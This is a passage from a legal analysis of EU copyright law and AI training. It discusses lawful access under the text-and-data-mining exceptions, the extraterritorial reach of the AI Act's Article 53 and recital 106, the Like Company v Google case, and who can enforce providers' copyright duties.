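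The circularity argument is stronger against a rule that requires permission to mine a work than against one that requires only permission to read it. A university with a journal subscription has permission to read the articles, and Article 3 still adds the freedom to mine them. Recital 14 supports the authors' conclusion better than the circularity argument does, because it lists "other lawful means" and freely available content alongside contracts.

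They don't treat all accessible content as lawful to use. Some cases are undisputed, such as when another exception allows the use or copyright doesn't cover it. Where the law doesn't expressly regulate a use, courts should first apply hard limits: effective technical protection, valid and enforceable contract terms or reservations of rights, and other binding restrictions. Within those limits, they should weigh softer criteria, including whether the content is freely available online, what the user knew, whether the purpose is commercial, which fundamental rights are at stake, and the three-step test.

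The authors would apply this framework to special situations, including general-purpose AI. They read the AI Act and the Code of Practice as further support for their view that a developer doesn't need prior permission for each work. They write that lawful conduct, due diligence and the regulatory context also matter. They would interpret the conditions more generously for a new activity that deserves treatment comparable to scientific research, but they don't say that commercial AI training in general deserves such treatment.

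If a newspaper's paywall is effective technical protection, a company that gets around it has no lawful access to the articles behind it. This follows directly from the Opinion's hard limits. A company that buys a subscription has access under a contract, which counts as lawful access under recital 14. By inference from Article 4, it still may not mine an article if the newspaper has opted out or the subscription terms forbid mining.

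If anyone can read an article without logging in, then on the Opinion's approach the company has lawful access without the newspaper's permission, provided that no hard limit applies. A valid opt-out is such a limit, but this changes little for a company, since an opt-out already removes the article from Article 4. It could matter much more to a university. If an opt-out made access unlawful, publishers could use it to defeat Article 3, from which they have no right to opt out. The 2025 Opinion had already called for attention to this risk. The 2026 Opinion probably avoids it, because it counts only "valid" reservations and says courts should keep the research exception effective, but this too is an inference.

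Lawful access is harder to judge for pirated copies, and the results for companies are all inferred from the softer criteria. A company that knowingly downloads novels from a pirate library to train a commercial model would very likely lack lawful access, because its knowledge and commercial purpose both count against it. *ACI Adam* supports the same conclusion. If a crawler picks up a photograph that a blogger reposted without permission, a court could find the company's access lawful, because the page is open to everyone and the company has no particular reason to suspect a problem. For research organisations, the Opinion itself goes further and warns against disproportionate duties to verify sources.

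If lawful access depends partly on due diligence, the training-content summary becomes more useful as evidence. OpenAI, for example, states that its crawler is not designed to circumvent paywalls and that it filters out some known piracy sites, and a court could take such conduct into account. Under the template, however, providers describe only the behaviour of their own crawlers, not that of the organisations that compiled their public datasets. AI Accountability Lab points to a report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignored paywalls. A provider could therefore respect every paywall itself and still train on paywalled articles from Common Crawl.

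### Does transparency help if the underlying law is weak?

The copyright scholar Adam Buick objects that transparency rules only make it easier to enforce copyright law as it stands. Where the law allows developers to train on a work, its author gains nothing from knowing that they did. Buick doubts that copyright law in many, perhaps most, countries can cope with generative AI. He gives the EU as an example, because the AI Act's disclosure rules serve to enforce a widely criticised opt-out.

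Buick is right about the limits of Article 53(1)(d), and the two Opinions largely support him. A summary can't settle who may opt out or what counts as lawful access, so Margoni and his colleagues ask for clarification of the first and propose an interpretation of the second. They don't present transparency as a way to pay authors either. In the 2025 Opinion, they treat remuneration as a separate problem and suggest studying collective payment schemes, contributions to cultural funds, or a remuneration right that authors would keep after transferring their copyright.

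The objection is less persuasive as an argument that disclosure will achieve little. A website owner who learns a crawler's name can block it from then on, and a publisher that knows a developer used its articles is better placed to negotiate a licence. The Commission also wants the summaries to serve people with interests other than copyright, including researchers and those whose personal data ended up in a model.

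Buick's argument also assumes that disclosure helps with enforcement, but the summaries published so far hardly do. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by a group that includes several Stanford researchers, finds that such policies often miss their aims, partly because their designers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office test the template's fields with the people who are supposed to use them. An author whose work a provider copied despite a valid opt-out already has the law on her side, but she lacks the name of the website or dataset the copy came from.

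## Do the duties reach models trained outside the EU, and who can enforce them?

In their 2025 Opinion, Margoni and his co-drafters contrast the two laws that providers must follow. The DSM Directive is private law, under which authors and publishers enforce their own rights in court, country by country. The AI Act is public law that regulates the safety of AI products, in the words of the European Copyright Society, "as a condition for importation and use in the EU". The difference matters most for models trained abroad. If a company copies millions of European articles in California and sells the finished model in Germany, EU copyright law may not cover anything it did, but the AI Act applies to it.

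Recital 108 states that the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules. A photographer can therefore sue for infringement whether or not the provider has complied with Article 53.

The drafters borrow a term from the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert to explain what Article 53 adds. In 2024 Peukert compared the new duties to the "horizontal meta-obligations" of hosting services and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law requires platforms to have procedures for dealing with posts that other laws make illegal. Article 53 similarly requires a policy for complying with copyright rules in other laws. A provider can breach it without infringing any copyright, for example by training only on nineteenth-century novels and never writing a policy. Having a good policy also doesn't rule out infringement, since a faulty crawler could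 copy a site that has opted out.

A meta-obligation can apply wherever a provider sells its model, but the underlying copyright rules still have territorial limits. Scholars disagree about what happens when their territorial scopes differ.

### What does the Act say about training abroad?

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2(1)(a)). This causes little difficulty for the training-content summary, because an American company can describe its American data collection without treating that collection as governed by EU copyright law.

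The copyright policy must cover training outside the EU, although this is harder to establish from Article 53(1)(c) alone. The article requires a policy to comply with *EU* copyright law, which does not govern copies made in California, so a literal reading could let the policy leave them out. Recital 106 rules out that reading by requiring compliance "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

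João Pedro Quintais, another of the Opinion's drafters, had already objected to this in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a November 2024 post on Wolters Kluwer's blog. His first objection is that recitals are not binding. They explain the purpose of a law, and the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that they cannot create rights or duties by themselves. Article 53(1)(c) doesn't mention training abroad, so in his view recital 106 adds a rule to the article instead of explaining it.

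Quintais's second objection is that copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's copyright covers only acts in that country. In infringement disputes, Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. Poesen (2025), in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, starts from the same article and also concludes that, by default, the law of the place of training governs the training. A company that made all its copies in the United States cannot have infringed the EU's TDM rules, and selling the model in the EU later doesn't change that, because the sale involves no mining.

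The Opinion cites Quintais's post and summarizes it in a few sentences, with more hedges. In the Opinion's wording, Recital 106 "arguably" goes beyond the article and "potentially" displaces territoriality. Quintais thanked Margoni for comments on earlier drafts of the post, so Margoni knew the full argument when he signed the more cautious Opinion.

### Market access or copyright law abroad?

Others defend the recital as a rule about market access. Abbamonte calls it a "market entry requirement", meaning that anyone who wants to sell a model in the EU has to meet EU standards, just as a foreign toymaker does. Stieper and Denger think Article 2(1)(a) is enough to give the EU's copyright directives effect against companies outside the EU. Rosati argues instead that EU law may govern copying abroad if the copying is functionally essential to a model that people use in the EU.

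Quintais rejects all three arguments. He replies to Rosati that copyright law treats mining a work and offering the finished model as separate acts under different rules, and that the AI Act also distinguishes training a model from placing it on the market. This reply is convincing. If an American film studio copies old newsreels in Los Angeles for research and later releases the film in France, French law governs the release but not the earlier copying.

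Quintais's case is less conclusive on what the AI Act itself requires. He finds it odd to penalise a provider for failing to comply with EU copyright law when it has respected all the copyright law that applied to it. But Article 53(1)(c) also requires providers to "identify and comply with" opt-outs expressed under Article 4(3), and a photographer who opts out on her website has expressed her opt-out wherever the crawler's servers are. The article's wording can therefore support the wider reading, and courts use recitals to choose between readings that a text allows. The duty would also add little under the narrow reading, because providers that copy works in the EU already have to respect opt-outs under the DSM Directive, and the others could avoid the duty by training elsewhere.

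The principle of *effet utile* also supports the wider reading. The Opinion applies it to the content of a copyright policy but doesn't address whether it also affects how far the duty reaches.

It is also not unusual for the EU to refuse a product because of conduct that was lawful where it happened. Its 2023 deforestation regulation, as adopted, bars coffee and beef from land cleared after 2020, even if the clearing was legal locally. But that regulation states the condition in its articles, while the AI Act has the decisive words only in a recital, which gives a provider facing a fine a serious defence.

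### A model trained in the United States on someone else's crawl

Peukert proposes a solution between the two readings: Article 53(1)(c) should apply if the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks that ordinary territoriality already produces a similar result. In his view, a provider must respect EU copyright law, including opt-outs, if any of the mining has a clear connection with EU territory, and scraping is the most obvious example.

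Suppose a photographer in Berlin keeps her pictures on a German server and disallows AI crawlers in her robots.txt file. An American non-profit scrapes her site anyway and adds the pictures to a public dataset. A company in Virginia downloads the dataset, trains a model on it there and offers the model in the EU.

| Step | Copyright law | Article 53 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The non-profit scrapes the site | EU law applies if the German server is a sufficient connection; otherwise US law | Does not apply, because the non-profit supplies no model |
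| The company copies the dataset and trains the model | US law | Does not apply until the model reaches the EU market |
| The company offers the model in the EU | No mining takes place, so there is no breach of the TDM rules | The company needs a policy and a summary; scholars dispute whether the policy must cover her opt-out |
| A chatbot built on the model reproduces her picture for a user in Berlin | EU law can apply to the output | Contains no express rule on outputs |

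The photographer's best claim about the copying is against the non-profit, but it could fail because the non-profit saved its copy in the United States, and a court might find that nobody reproduced the picture in Germany. If she had used an American hosting company, she would not even have the German server as a connection to Germany. It is hard to see why her protection should depend on where she rents web space.

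The company in Virginia has much more money than the non-profit, but it never scraped her site. Her case falls into the gap that the European Copyright Society identifies, since Article 53 doesn't bind dataset makers such as Common Crawl and LAION. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover distributors, importers and other third parties, but contain no copyright obligations.

Quintais finds it difficult to see how a provider could make opt-outs effective for data that somebody else lawfully scraped. The provider could at least partly do so by checking the current robots.txt file of every site in the dataset before training and discarding pages whose owners object. This would involve checking a very large number of sites and would miss opt-outs in other forms, but it would have found the photographer's opt-out.

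She could also argue that a picture the model has memorised counts as a copy, a question the Opinion leaves open. If it does, that copy entered the EU inside the model, and the place of training would matter less.

### Voluntary extraterritoriality

The first drafts of the Code of Practice offered a way around the dispute. Providers that signed would promise to offer a model in the EU only if they had followed EU copyright law throughout its development, wherever that took place. A court would then not have to apply EU law to copying in Virginia, because the company would have agreed to follow EU standards there. Quintais called this "voluntary extraterritoriality", and the Opinion adopts the phrase.

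The first draft, of November 2024, would also have had providers make reasonable checks before contracting for a third-party dataset, including on whether its maker had respected opt-outs. In the second draft, of December 2024, the policy covered "all phases of the development of a general-purpose model", from collecting data to placing the model on the market.

Quintais considered this approach consistent with EU copyright law and more promising than recital 106. The Opinion, which he helped draft and which came out a few months later, is less favourable and says that the Commission is "side-stepping the issue".

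The final Code of July 2025 keeps part of the idea. Signatories promise to have a copyright policy for every general-purpose model they place on the EU market, and their crawling commitments contain no exception for crawlers that run outside the EU, so a signatory crawling from Virginia has to obey robots.txt there. But the final text drops the second draft's reference to all phases of development and its promise to check third-party datasets. The crawling commitments cover only crawlers that signatories run themselves or have others run for them, so the company in the example could sign the Code and still train on the photographer's pictures.

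The voluntary Code of Practice also binds only the providers that sign it, and Meta refused to in July 2025. For providers that haven't signed, whether Article 53 covers training outside the EU still depends on how much legal weight recital 106 carries.

### *Like Company v Google*

The Court of Justice could settle the territorial question, but probably not in the first generative AI case to reach it. In that case, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains about how Google's Gemini chatbot used articles from its news sites. Its example is a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). When asked for a summary, Gemini added a pool with exact dimensions that the article did not mention. The company relies on the separate right that Article 15 of the DSM Directive gives press publishers over online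 uses of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

Preiss (2026) reported for MLex that, at the hearing on 10 March 2026, the judges asked whether Google's training outside the EU escapes copyright rules. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of 3 November addresses whether EU law can protect works against such training, but he considers that part of the case hypothetical. He warns that his views on hypothetical matters are sometimes only provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

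The Advocate General calls the training questions hypothetical because there is a lack of evidence that Google trained on the publisher's articles and because, in his view, training a model is not an "online use" of a press publication, so Article 15 wouldn't cover it. He still advises that the TDM exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Both this advice and his finding that the three-step test doesn't require a different interpretation agree with the ECS's position on TDM.

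Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, summarises the limits of this permission. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. They must respect machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt and Google's signal, Google-Extended. Szpunar thinks that even a reservation in a website's terms of use can be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. He refers rightholders to the AI Act's training-content summary to check whether a developer has respected an opt-out. This is optimistic, because few providers have named the websites they crawled.

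Szpunar finds, however, that Article 15 can apply to the chatbot's answers without breaching the principle of territoriality. He also finds that an answer can infringe the publisher's right in some circumstances, for example if it follows an article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. A European publisher challenging a model trained in America may therefore find a claim about outputs more useful than one about training. Such a claim would not help an author whose work was used to train the model but never appears recognisably in its answers.

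Margoni had argued for a similar separation in the European Copyright Society's comment on the case, which he wrote with three others, including Peukert, who took no part in the 2025 Opinion. The comment appeared in March 2026 and then in a journal as Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. The Society urges the Court to be cautious. It objects that the Hungarian court mixed up chatbots, language models and search engines, and confused questions about training with questions about what a chatbot does with press articles. If the Court accepts the case, the Society suggests concentrating on the two questions about the chatbot's use of the articles. Szpunar recommends the same focus.

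They also fear that a rash ruling could push Europe towards an economy of licences, in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, and still leave the problems of creators' consent and pay unsolved. In the same month, the European Parliament took a more interventionist line in a resolution on copyright and generative AI that called for EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. That would give recital 106 the legal force it now lacks, but the resolution isn't binding, and the change would need legislation.

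An Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the Court either. In late November 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation.

### Who can act against a provider?

Rightholders have to act against copyright infringement themselves. A photographer, for example, has to sue in a national court and prove that the provider copied her work in a country where she has protection, and she can ask for damages. The Commission enforces Article 53 of the AI Act through the AI Office and can fine providers, but none of the money goes to rightholders. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

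Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Ignoring such a request can itself lead to a fine. The AI Office began with the requests for information it sent in August. Its powers work well for models trained abroad because they govern access to the EU market, wherever the copying happened. Under recital 108, however, the AI Office doesn't assess the training data work by work, so it could find that a company's policy ignores robots.txt but not that the company copied a particular photograph.

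Authors have little formal influence over this process. Article 89 of the Act gives firms that build on a model the right to lodge a complaint and does not mention rightholders. Signatories of the Code promise to provide a contact point for rightholders' complaints, but those complaints go to the company itself.

The Opinion notes that the Act doesn't currently provide for private claims, and suggests exploring an analogy with competition law. When the Commission finds that manufacturers ran a cartel, their customers can sue for the higher prices they paid without having to prove that the cartel existed, because national courts must accept the Commission's finding. Under a similar rule, if the AI Office found that a provider had ignored photographers' opt-outs, the photographers could claim compensation.

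The analogy with competition law is attractive because it would spare individuals the most expensive part of the case. But a cartel's customers can prove what they bought with invoices, while a photographer would still have to prove that her pictures were in the training data, which the AI Office's finding wouldn't show. Article 53 also has no equivalent of the directive the EU passed in 2014 to make competition damages claims workable.

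The proposal also conflicts with the Opinion's own concern about territoriality when training takes place outside the EU. Damages for a breach of Article 53 could compensate the photographer for copying in Virginia that EU copyright law doesn't reach. If recital 106 strains territoriality when the penalty is an administrative fine, a private claim for the lost licence fee would strain it more, because it would closely resemble a copyright claim. The Opinion doesn't discuss this conflict and says only that the analogy may be worth exploring.

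National law might allow private claims sooner. In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code lets people claim damages if they are harmed by the breach of a statute meant to protect them, and section 3a of the Unfair Competition Act lets competitors sue over breaches of rules on market conduct. A German court would first have to decide whether Article 53 is either kind of rule. For the training-content summary, a claimant could point to the purpose stated in recital 107. A provider would answer that the EU legislature gave enforcement to the Commission and deliberately kept it separate from copyright claims.
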